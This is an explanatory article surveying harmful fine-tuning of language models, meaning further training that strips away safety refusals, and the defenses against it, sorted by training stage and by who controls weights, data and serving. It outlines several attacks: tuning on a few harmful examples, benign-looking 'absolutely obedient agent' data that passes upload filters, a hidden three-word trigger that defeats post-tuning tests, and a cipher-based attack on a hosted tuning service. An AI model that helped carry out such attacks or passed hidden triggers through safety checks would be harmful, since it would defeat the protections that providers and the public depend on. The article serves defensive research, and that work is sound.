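# Defenses against harmful fine-tuning, sorted by training stage and by who can deploy them

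## Harmful fine-tuning and the parties who could prevent it

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests. It can be deliberate, as when someone trains a chatbot on worked examples of fraud until it stops refusing to help with fraud. It can also be accidental, because training on ordinary business data can weaken a model's refusals. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists nearly forty defenses and sorts them by when they act. Who can use a given defense depends on who holds the model, who supplies the data and who sets up the training, and these roles pass between parties during the life of a single model.

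### From pre-training to a customer's model

In pre-training, a developer first trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces the base checkpoint, a file of weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. A base checkpoint will continue almost any text, including harmful text. In the alignment run, the developer then trains the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This produces the aligned checkpoint, usually the "chat" or "instruct" version of a model. Until this point, the developer alone has held the weights, supplied the data and chosen every setting.

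Much of an alignment run consists of supervised fine-tuning. (Another common ingredient is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer.) In supervised fine-tuning the trainer pairs a prompt with the answer the model ought to give, then adjusts the weights so that this answer becomes more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

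$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

where θ stands for the starting weights and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user message u and a target answer a. The sum shrinks as the target answers become more likely. Nothing in the expression depends on whether a target answer is a refusal or a bomb recipe, so the procedure that puts refusals in can also take them out.

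Defenders work with two kinds of data. An alignment dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals, while a harmful dataset pairs them with compliant answers. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, illustrate the first with a question about making a bomb that gets an apology, and the second with a question about writing a software virus that gets a yes. Defenders use harmful datasets to simulate the attack or to test whether a defense works. Huang and colleagues insist that the defender's harmful examples differ from the attacker's, because success against attack data already used to build the defense would not show that it works. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, point out that public collections such as BeaverTails supply both kinds of data.

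Once the aligned checkpoint exists, the developer either keeps the weights or releases them. A closed vendor keeps them on its own servers and gives customers access to the model through an API, a programming interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Customers can still update the model with their own data, but without direct access to its parameters (Stanford HAI, 2024). Anyone can download, copy and alter released weights. Open-weight hosts, companies that tune or serve released models for customers, fall between these two cases. They have the weights and run the training, but they usually had no part in the alignment run and cannot control other people's copies.

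The next stage is the tuning job, a single run in which the operator of the service trains the aligned checkpoint on examples the customer supplies. Papers differ on who controls the training settings. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, customers have no control over them. In the experiments that Qi and colleagues ran on OpenAI's service in 2023, the customer could set only the number of epochs (passes through the data). *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) treats an attacker who controls the settings as the realistic case. A defense that works only at a low learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) is therefore safe only where the operator fixes that rate.

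Many tuning jobs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, they contain only 65,536 in total, and training adjusts only these. Huang and colleagues call the method light enough for a large-scale service. Training fewer numbers gives no protection against harmful fine-tuning, and several of the attacks in their survey use LoRA.

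| Situation | Who holds the weights | Who supplies the data | Who chooses the settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training and alignment run | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Tuning job at a closed vendor | Vendor | Customer | Vendor, except for any it leaves to the customer |
| Tuning job at an open-weight host | Host, and anyone else with a copy | Customer | Host, except for any it leaves to the customer |
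| Tuning on one's own machine | Whoever does the tuning | The same person | The same person |

The last step is serving, when the tuned model answers real requests. A vendor or host that serves the model can inspect its inputs and outputs, or refuse to put it online. If the model runs on a private machine, no one else can inspect its use. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why vendors generally don't repeat the alignment training after every tuning job. The alignment data is typically large, so repeating the training for each job costs too much, and the extra training can undo the tuning the customer paid for.

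### The 2023 demonstration

Qi and colleagues were among several groups that showed in late 2023 how little training it takes to remove refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst rating.

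Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for five epochs raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent and cost less than 20 cents. The same ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3 to 50.0 percent in five weight updates, and a hundred examples raised it to 80.0 percent. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the harmful behavior had generalized beyond them.

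A filter on uploaded data looks like the obvious remedy, and the same experiments show why it falls short. OpenAI's filter at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. A stricter one would have done better, since GPT-4 in its role as judge recognized all of them. But the researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content whatever, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and cheerfully carries out innocent requests. No filter they tried flagged these, GPT-4 included, and after ten epochs GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate stood at 87.3 percent. (After three epochs it was only 7.3 percent, which gives some idea of how much the settings matter.)

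The third experiment involved no attacker. One epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5 to 31.8 percent and that of Llama-2 from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. The paper suggests that the model may forget its earlier alignment or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, but it does not settle which. For Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

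Those models are long out of date, and the researchers reported their results to OpenAI before publishing. According to Huang and colleagues, large providers have since begun to filter uploads. The weakness persists, however, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that purely benign samples can still compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no defense in place. The share of harmful answers was 15.1 percent after tuning on clean data, 21.0 percent when 5 percent of the examples were harmful and 27.6 percent when 10 percent were, but it fell to 25.8 percent when 15 percent were.

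### Two attackers

The first attacker can only upload a dataset to a hosted service and use the tuned model, without access to its weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that a customer might poison a model to frame the provider, whose server then delivers the harmful answer. They think the "attacker" is more often a customer who never checked the data.

The second attacker has the weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) assumes this attacker controls the data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of the risks of its own open-weight model gpt-oss, assumes an adversary with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget. That adversary might train away refusals and then train the model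 in biology or hacking.

Li and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of access: planting bad samples in data that someone else will train on, and publishing a corrupted LoRA add-on for others to download. The uploader and the weight-holder matter most in determining who can deploy a defense.

One simple defense is to mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusal examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after tuning was 23.0 percent instead of 91.8, though still far above the 1.8 percent it started from. A closed vendor could make the mixing compulsory, but someone who has the weights and runs the fine-tuning themselves can leave the refusals out.

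A vendor also needs control over the fine-tuning job to test the tuned model and decline to serve it. That control doesn't guarantee that the defense succeeds, because an uploader may be able to train the model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when three nonsense words followed them. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2 percent on the ordinary test and 63.3 percent with the words added.

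Defenses inside the weights themselves seem more promising against the second attacker, because they travel with every copy. The trouble is the order of moves. The developer commits to a defense before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) states what full protection would require:

$$\forall t \in T,\quad f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$$

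The harmfulness f of the protected model M\* must stay at or below a tolerable level φ after any number t of training steps on harmful data. A closed vendor needs this to hold only for as many steps as it is willing to run, but no vendor can limit how many steps someone with the weights runs.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses against prolonged harmful fine-tuning. They applied each defense to four open-weight models and trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released, though even a small rise would meet that criterion. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on the harmfulness scale. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the attack also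 damaged the model's general ability. Delaying an attack helps somewhat against a careless or impatient attacker, but it is a poor basis for calling a release safe.

The second attacker can also avoid the defended copy by using an earlier undefended release or a comparable model from another developer, if either is available. Developers cannot harden copies that people have already downloaded.

This is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which judges that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Stanford HAI's warning that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones is compatible with that judgment, because a closed vendor's advantage lies in the controls it can apply. A vendor that offers fine-tuning without applying them loses much of that advantage.

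### Harmful score and fine-tune accuracy

Two measurements recur throughout this literature. The harmful score is the share of a model's answers to harmful test requests that a judge model marks as harmful, so lower is safer. Fine-tune accuracy is the tuned model's accuracy on the customer's own task, which Liu and colleagues measure on examples held back from training. Papers measure harmfulness under different names and in different ways, so their percentages may not be comparable. Huang and colleagues note that some papers count answers flagged by a moderation model, others ask GPT-4 for a rating on a five-point scale, and at least one matches strings of text. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is stricter than the harmful score because it counts only answers that receive the worst rating.

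One number is not enough to evaluate a model. For example, suppose a company wants a model that sends customer complaints to the right department. It tests each candidate on 200 harmful requests and 500 complaints.

| Candidate | Harmful answers | Harmful score | Complaints sent correctly | Fine-tune accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned checkpoint, before tuning | 6 of 200 | 3% | 300 of 500 | 60% |
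| Tuned without a defense | 80 of 200 | 40% | 450 of 500 | 90% |
| Defense A: the model refuses every request | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% |
| Defense B: the model learns nothing | 6 of 200 | 3% | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Defense C | 14 of 200 | 7% | 440 of 500 | 88% |

Defense A has the best harmful score, but its model answers "I can't help with that" to a complaint about a late parcel. Defense B ranks second because it stops fine-tuning from having much effect. Readers can see that C is the defense worth using only if the table also reports task accuracy. The table also needs a row for the model before fine-tuning, because without it a reader could think the model learned to reach B's 60 percent accuracy during fine-tuning.

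Huang and colleagues found that task accuracy hardly changed as the share of harmful data rose, so a customer who checks only accuracy will see nothing wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues held the harmful share at 20 percent and increased the number of examples, accuracy and harmfulness rose together. A defense can therefore lower the harmful score just by making the model learn less.

Some defenses are designed to destroy a model's general ability once harmful training begins. A hosted service would consider that a failure, because its customers need a tuned model that can do its job. But if an attacker has the weights of an open-weight model, the same loss of ability in the attacker's copy means the developer's defense has worked, provided that honest users can still tune theirs. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the resulting model is both harmful and still capable.

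## Two ways to sort a defense: when it acts and what access it needs

Sorting defenses by when they act is easy and works well for some purposes. But a company deciding whether it could use a particular defense needs to know which weights, data and controls the method requires, and whether the company has them.

### Sorting by stage

Huang and colleagues call a defense alignment-stage if it changes only the alignment run, to produce a model that keeps refusing harmful requests after later tuning. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the tuning job. It may keep the tuned model close to the aligned one, mix refusals into the customer's data, alter the system prompt, or remove harmful examples before training begins. A post-fine-tuning defense repairs a model that tuning has already damaged, for instance by setting to zero the weights that seem responsible for harmful answers. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain,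 Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for running different defenses on the same tuning tasks, uses the same three groups.

A later version of the survey adds a pre-training stage with two lines of work. One team removed harmful text from the pre-training corpus and found that harmful fine-tuning then had less effect. Another proposed an optimizer meant to help a model keep its abilities under a wider range of weight changes. Other passages of the same version still list only three stages.

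A developer that hardens a model during the alignment run does the work only once. Li and colleagues point out that this avoids adding work to every customer's fine-tuning job. But nobody has seen the customer's data at that stage, so the defender has to guess what an attack will look like, often by training against a harmful dataset.

For that reason Huang and colleagues expect such defenses to do better against openly harmful data than against harmless-looking data. They expect the same of filters, which work by finding harmful examples. Keeping the tuned model close to the aligned one should help in both cases, because both kinds of data move the weights. A repair after tuning doesn't depend on which data did the damage. All of this is reasoning from how the methods work. The survey draws no firm conclusion, because researchers have tested defenses against different attacks and on different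 datasets. Hossain and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of 24 recent defenses were evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other defense used.

### The assumption of a single provider

Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the service provider carries out the defense and has full control over alignment, tuning and deployment. They also assume that it keeps an alignment dataset and a harmful dataset for the defense. Hossain and colleagues likewise assume that the platform controls the alignment data.

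Under that assumption, one company carries out all the stages in sequence, so it can use a defense from any of them. The question of who could deploy a method alone arises only when different companies do the work, and the stage label doesn't help answer it.

Suppose Meta aligns and releases a model, a hosting company tunes it for a bank, and the bank serves the result on its own machines. Meta can't control the tuning, and the host can't change Meta's alignment run. The bank can try to repair the tuned weights, but it didn't control how the host trained them. Some defenses require control of both tuning and serving. The survey's fine-tuning stage includes methods that train the model with one system prompt and serve it with another, which the host in this example would need the bank's help to carry out.

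The access a defense needs is easy to overlook in experiments, where one researcher has the weights, the alignment data and the customer's data on the same machine. The SafeTuneBed toolkit requires every defense, whatever its stage, to supply the same basic function, which takes a dataset and returns a tuned model. This makes methods easier to compare, but a good result is evidence only that the method can work for someone who has the weights and both datasets.

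In an appendix, Huang and colleagues list what the attacker and the defender each control in several situations. The table shows what the defender controls in four of them. A "trigger" here is a hidden phrase that switches off the model's refusals.

| Situation | Defender | Controls alignment? | Controls tuning? | Controls deployment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer attacks through a tuning service | The service provider | Yes | Partly | Yes |
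| Someone attacks a released model after downloading it | The developer | Yes | No | No |
| A developer hides a trigger in released weights | The company that uses the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| A developer hides a trigger in a model available only through an API | The company that builds on the API | No | No | No |

According to the main text, the service provider has full control over tuning, but the appendix lists only partial control. The appendix seems more accurate, since the customer supplies the data.

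Huang and colleagues are pessimistic that a developer can defend a model once people can download its weights. They also doubt that the developer has much reason to worry. If users tune and serve the model themselves, the developer isn't clearly responsible for its answers. A user could even take a model that was already unsafe and claim that it came from the developer's release, in which case no defense would help. Both points are about blame, but a developer may still want to stop its model from helping someone commit fraud or build a bomb, whoever is legally responsible.

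### Timing and the state of the model

Li and colleagues sort both attacks and defenses by whether they occur before, during or after tuning. Their pre-tuning phase includes choosing a model, aligning it, preparing alignment data and setting the initial weights. The during-tuning phase is when training updates the weights. The post-tuning phase covers what people do with the resulting model, such as merging it with other models, attaching LoRA add-ons, sharing it or deploying it. They exclude pre-training because attacks and defenses there involve very different resources and assumptions.

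These phases resemble the stages of Huang and colleagues, and many methods fall in the same place under both schemes, but the boundaries differ. An alignment-stage defense changes the alignment run, so only the company conducting that run can apply it. A pre-tuning defense is any preparation of the model before the tuning job starts, which could include work on a released chat model by a company that had no part in aligning it.

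Li and colleagues also treat the timing of a method and the state of the model as separate dimensions. They call a model "instruct" if it has had safety alignment before the phase begins, and "base" if it hasn't. They define a post-tuning defense as one that works on weights after training has finished, and the model may never have learned to refuse anything. A during-tuning defense can also start from a base model. The distinction matters in practice because the success of a defense in their experiments depended partly on the model's alignment state.

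Recording the starting model is a step toward sorting by access, because the base and instruct versions are different files and a company may have one without the other. Li and colleagues go further by ranking levels of access to the model. At the highest level, the defender has all the weights. Below that, it has only the weights of an add-on such as a LoRA module, then only the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and finally only the text of the answers. They count the access a defense needs as one of its drawbacks. A method that needs less access is easier to deploy, but it can usually detect or repair less.

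This ranking is useful for a defender examining a finished model, but it leaves out control over someone else's training run. Meta, for example, has all the weights of its released Llama models but can't add refusal examples to a fine-tuning job on someone else's computer.

Defenses in the same phase can need very different kinds of access. The survey by Li and colleagues includes a summary table of six pre-tuning defenses and the capability each needs. Two need access to the weights during alignment training. A third needs gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights) computed on harmful data, and a fourth needs pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A fifth needs only control over the prompt template, and the sixth needs control over the training data and over a prefix that the server adds to prompts. A company that writes its own prompt templates but had no part in the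 alignment run could use only some of these.

### Four questions about required access

A reader who wants to know who can deploy a defense can look for the answers to four questions in the paper that proposes it:

1. Which checkpoints does the method start from?
2. Whose data and which training settings must the defender control?
3. Must anything stay in place at serving time?
4. Can the person whom the defense targets skip it?

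The answers about checkpoints, control and serving together define the access a method requires. A party can run the defense alone if and only if it has all of that access. The answer about skipping determines whether the defense is enforceable.

A method may start from a base checkpoint, an aligned checkpoint or a tuned model, and some methods need more than one. Huang and colleagues describe a repair that compares the weights of the unaligned and aligned versions of a model to work out which directions of change are safe, then restricts the customer's update to those directions. Anyone can do this with Llama-2, because Meta released both versions. If a developer released only the chat version, outsiders would lack the unaligned weights, but the developer could still use the method. The checkpoint used in experiments may also differ from the one the method requires, so it is worth checking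 which one a paper reports.

**Data and settings.** Almost anyone can use a defense that needs only a public collection of harmful requests and refusals, since such collections can be downloaded. To filter the customer's data, a defender must be able to read the examples and delete some of them. A defender can penalize the model for moving away from the aligned checkpoint without changing the data, but must be able to change the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. A customer who can only upload a file to a hosted service can't change the loss.

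Operators of tuning services sometimes use their control over training settings for security. Li and colleagues describe an attack on Google's tuning service for its Gemini models in which the attackers set the learning rate so low that training barely changed the model. They then used the loss values that the service returned to write better prompt injections (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions). Google responded by restricting the minimum learning rate and batch size, which made the service somewhat less useful. Only the party that runs the tuning job can apply this remedy, though the attack it addressed wasn't harmful fine-tuning.

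**Serving.** Some defenses are complete before anyone uses the model, and their effect stays in the weights. Others depend on the server acting on every request. In one method, the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests that follow a secret prefix, then adds that prefix to every user's prompt. Li and colleagues note that this is of limited use with open weights, or wherever users control the whole input. If a host tunes a model this way and then hands over the weights, the new owner would have to add the prefix too.

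The access a method requires doesn't depend on the attacker, but whether someone can skip the defense does. A careless customer has no reason to skip it, an uploader controls only the contents of a file, and a person with the weights also controls training and serving.

A rough test of whether a defense is enforceable is to compare what the defender must control with what the attacker controls. If a defense depends on the training loss and the attacker chooses the loss, the attacker can choose a different one. The test misses some failures, because an attacker who can't switch off hardening may still be able to train past it or use an unhardened copy. A defense is enforceable only if the attacker can do none of these things.

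An uploader who can't skip a defense may still be able to beat it. Li and colleagues report an attack on GPT-4 through OpenAI's tuning service. The researchers first used harmless data to teach the model a cipher, then trained it on harmful questions and answers written in that cipher, along with plain-text refusals so that it would still look safe. The attack defeated a combination of data screening, added safety examples, testing after tuning and a classifier that checked outputs. A vendor can impose all four on every customer, and an uploader can't turn any of them off. Enforcing a defense ensures that it runs, but only experiments can establish how well it works.

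### Mixing refusals into a customer's data

Qi and colleagues tried mixing refusals into the training data, and this defense is a simple test case for the four questions. Suppose a company wants to train a released chat model on 1,000 customer complaints, each labeled with the department that should handle it. Before training starts, someone adds 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. This person could work for the host or for the customer.

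| Question | The host runs the job | The customer runs the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which checkpoints? | The aligned checkpoint, which the host has | The same checkpoint, which the customer downloads |
| Whose data, which settings? | A public set of refusals, and the ability to add them to the customer's examples | A public set of refusals; the other examples already belong to the customer |
| Anything at serving time? | No | No |
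| Can the customer skip it? | Not on the host's service | Yes |

In the terms of Huang and colleagues, this is a fine-tuning-stage defense in both columns. Both parties can run it, and neither needs the base checkpoint or any part in the original alignment run. The host doesn't have to read the complaints unless it uses a variant in the survey where the safety examples match the format and style of the customer's data. Nothing has to stay in place at serving time, so the host could deliver the tuned weights to the customer, and the weights would keep whatever protection the refusals had given.

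When the host runs the fine-tuning job, it can add 100 refusals to a customer's 1,000 examples and train on all 1,100. The customer can't remove the refusals and may not know they are there. A malicious customer could fill the upload with harmful examples to try to outweigh them, but the model would still train on the refusals.

However, the host can't stop a customer from training the model elsewhere. The original weights are public, so a customer with suitable hardware can tune the same model without any refusals. If the host delivers the tuned weights, the customer can also train those further. The defense is therefore enforceable only against customers who depend on the host to train and serve the model, though it also protects careless customers, who aren't trying to escape it. A closed vendor is in a stronger position as long as its weights stay private, because customers have no other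 copy of its model to train.

When the customer runs the job, the training and the resulting model can be identical to what the developer would produce, but the customer decides whether to include the refusals. An honest company has good reason to include them, while someone who wants an unsafe model will leave them out. The developer could require the refusals in its license, but it can't inspect a private training run to check compliance.

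## Hardening a model before customers tune it

A developer that can't supervise later tuning jobs can still harden the model before those jobs start. Most alignment-stage defenses do this by training the model against an imitation of a harmful tuning job.

Nearly all of these defenses use two losses, both functions of the model's weights w. The alignment loss f(w) is the average of −log p over the tokens of the refusals in an alignment dataset, where p is the probability that the model gives each token. It is low when the model readily refuses. The harmful loss h(w) is the same average over the compliant answers in a harmful dataset, so it is low when the model readily complies. At a harmful loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the next token of a harmful answer a probability of about 14 percent (e to the power −2.0). At a loss of 1.2, the probability is about 30 percent.

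Ordinary supervised alignment lowers f(w) and ignores h(w). In the survey's own experiments on Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues found that harmful tuning moves both losses the wrong way: the model forgets its refusals, and it also recovers harmful knowledge from pre-training. Vaccine addresses the forgetting, while RepNoise, TAR and Booster mostly address the recovery. (The group that wrote the survey also designed Vaccine and Booster, so much of the evidence on those two comes from their inventors.)

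### Vaccine and RepNoise: training on the activations

Vaccine, a method from 2024, was motivated by a measurement of how tuning changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as text passes through it. The researchers ran an alignment dataset through a model before and after tuning and recorded the output of every attention layer (a part of the network that combines information from different tokens). The distance between the two sets of outputs grew with the share of harmful data in the tuning job. The researchers call this change embedding drift.

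Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing even when its activations shift in the worst possible direction:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\delta_l\| \le \rho}\ f(w;\ a_l + \delta_l)$$

Here aₗ is the output of attention layer l, δ is a shift added to that output, and ρ is the maximum size of the shift. The inner maximization searches for the shift that most weakens the model's refusals. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that shift.

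Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, set out the calculation for a single training step. A first pass through the model finds the gradient g of the alignment loss with respect to each layer's output, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The method then rescales that gradient to length ρ:

$$\delta_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

Suppose a layer had only two activations and their gradient were (3, 4). Dividing the gradient by its length, 5, and multiplying by ρ, set here to 2, would give a shift of (1.2, 1.6). A second pass adds the shifts to the activations, measures the alignment loss again and updates the weights to reduce it. A larger ρ prepares the model for more drift but makes the refusals harder to learn.

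Vaccine needs only requests and refusals, not harmful answers, so its data is easy to supply. But its inventors later argued that refusals alone may contain too little information about the attack.

RepNoise also uses the harmful answers. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed training the model until its activations on harmful text look like random noise. The reasoning is that fine-tuning builds on what the network already computes about, say, making a weapon. If the activations carry no usable information about it, fine-tuning has to teach the model much more.

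The term that does this is a maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a standard measure of the distance between two collections of samples:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n, n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z, n)]$$

Here z and z′ are activations on two harmful texts, n and n′ are two random draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and k is a function that is large when its two inputs are close together. 𝔼 is an average over many pairs. When the activations have exactly the same distribution as the random draws, the three averages cancel and the distance is zero. Training reduces this distance, but the rest of the training loss has to keep the model useful, because a network that produced noise for every text would also minimize the distance.

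The Booster paper points out that harmful tuning can, under some conditions, reshape activations that were noise in the aligned checkpoint. RepNoise did little in the paper's tests.

### TAR and Booster: simulating the attack

A more direct way to prepare for harmful tuning is to carry some out during the alignment run and train on the result. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, which doesn't have to withstand tuning. They then solve

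$$\min_{w}\ \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(w);\,D_{TR})\big] + \lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(w;\,D_{retain})$$

A is a set of simulated attacks, and attack(w) is the model's weights after training under one of them. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe on the dataset D_TR. The retain loss is low when the unattacked model still works well on ordinary text. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

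In every round, TAR samples attacks and runs each for 64 training steps on a copy of the model. It measures the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights. Tracing exactly how a small change in the original weights would have altered all 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights. The retain loss combines the usual next-token loss with a penalty on any change in the model's internal activations on ordinary text.

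To restrict a model's knowledge about weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues use a tamper-resistance loss that maximizes entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This eventually held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps. When they instead reversed the sign of the attacker's own loss, so that the defender raised what the attacker lowered, the harmful loss rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack and then dropped back to a low level. To protect refusals, they use a preference loss, which is low when the model favors a preferred answer over a rejected one.

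TAR makes a model less capable even before anyone attacks it. Accuracy on general exam questions fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biosecurity, chemical and cybersecurity versions of a hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The version that protects refusals scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.1 for the original model. Customers of a hosted service would get the weaker model even if their data were harmless. Tamirisa and colleagues designed and tested TAR against attackers who have the weights, so their safety results don't measure how well it would work against someone who can only upload a file.

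Booster simulates just one step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, minimize

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

The gradient ∇h(w) is the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights the way a harmful tuning job would. Dividing by its length and multiplying by α gives every simulated step length α. The bracketed term is therefore how much one simulated step lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets how much that drop counts relative to the ordinary alignment loss.

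For a small step, the drop in harmful loss is roughly α times the length of the harmful gradient. Booster in effect searches for weights where the model refuses and the harmful loss is nearly flat, so an attacker following the gradient makes slow progress.

Each update takes three gradients. The first comes from a batch of refusals, the second from a batch of harmful answers at the current weights, and the third from the same harmful batch at the shifted weights w′. With learning rate η, the new weights are

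$$w - \eta\,\big(\nabla f(w) + \lambda\,[\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')]\big)$$

An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, which describe how the harmful gradient changes with the weights. These take a great deal of computation for a model with billions of weights, and Booster leaves them out.

### Two candidate models compared

TAR and Booster both measure the harmful loss after a simulated attack, but a small example shows how they differ. It uses a one-step simplification of TAR from an appendix to *Booster*, in which the defender tries to make the harmful loss after the step as high as possible. Suppose a developer has two candidate models and runs the same simulated step on both.

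| Candidate | Harmful loss before the step | Harmful loss after the step | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

On the harmful-loss terms alone, A does better under Booster and B does better under TAR. Booster's term measures how much an attack lowers the harmful loss, and A's drop of 0.8 is smaller than B's drop of 1.0. TAR's term measures the harmful loss after the attack, and B's loss of 2.0 is higher than A's 1.2.

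After the step, B's harmful loss is the same as A's was before it. B typically gives the next token of a harmful answer a probability of 14 percent, and A now gives it 30 percent. On these numbers alone, B looks like the safer model to tune, but Booster's term doesn't reflect that. A third candidate whose harmful loss fell from 0.5 to 0.4 would score even better than A on this term, although it would already give harmful tokens a probability of about 61 percent. Booster depends on the alignment loss f(w) to exclude such models.

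Measurements on real models fit this reading. In the Booster experiments, the hardened model began tuning with a lower harmful loss than a model with ordinary alignment. But the hardened model's harmful loss fell slowly during tuning, while the ordinary model's fell steeply and was well below the hardened model's after 2,000 steps.

The Booster team also tried training directly for a high level of harmful loss after the step, but training became unstable, the harmful loss exploded, and the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word. Tamirisa and colleagues cite the same danger of divergence as one reason for choosing entropy. Booster focuses on the drop in harmful loss partly for a practical reason, because a developer can train against the drop without wrecking the model.

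### SDD, CTRAP and SEAM: making harmful tuning ruin the model

Three methods from 2025 try to make a model break down, but only if somebody tunes it on harmful data. A model that just repeats one word, for example, is useless to everyone, including an attacker. Until then the model should behave normally, and it should still work after tuning on ordinary tasks.

SDD (Self-Degraded Defense), from Chen and colleagues, has the simplest training objective of the three. The developer pairs each harmful request with a well-written answer to an unrelated question, so a request for help forging a passport might get a clear explanation of how to prune roses. Training is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes the average of −log p over these mismatched answers and doesn't simulate an attack. To get harmful answers out of the model, an attacker has to make the good but irrelevant ones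 less likely. Chen and colleagues argue that pushing down fluent, informative text damages the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a model that no longer refuses but can't follow the instruction either.

CTRAP, whose name refers to a collapse trap, simulates an attack step as Booster does but then tests the model on ordinary text. In outline, its objective is

$$\min_{w}\ f(w) + \lambda\,c\big(w - \alpha\,\nabla h(w)\big)$$

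The collapse loss c is the average of −log p for one fixed, meaningless token at every position in a set of ordinary texts, so it is low when the model outputs that token whatever the input. CTRAP computes c only at the weights that follow a harmful step. This trains a model that refuses now but would start repeating the token if someone pushed its weights in the harmful direction. TAR and CTRAP both score the model after a simulated attack, but TAR tries to limit the damage to harmful topics, while CTRAP spreads it to everything.

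SEAM works on the relation between two gradients. Let u(w) be the model's loss on general data, such as everyday instructions and good answers. The central term in SEAM's objective is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\nabla h(w)\cdot\nabla u(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|\,\|\nabla u(w)\|}$$

which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes it towards −1. The reason becomes clear from what one step of harmful tuning, with learning rate η, does to the general loss:

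$$u\big(w - \eta\,\nabla h(w)\big) \approx u(w) - \eta\,\nabla h(w)\cdot\nabla u(w)$$

If the product of the two gradients is −0.8 and η is 0.1, the general loss rises by about 0.08 in one step. An attacker who lowers the harmful loss therefore raises the general loss with the same update. SEAM also adds a term that trains the model on refusals and another that raises the initial harmful loss, so that an attacker has to lower it further and damages the model more in the process.

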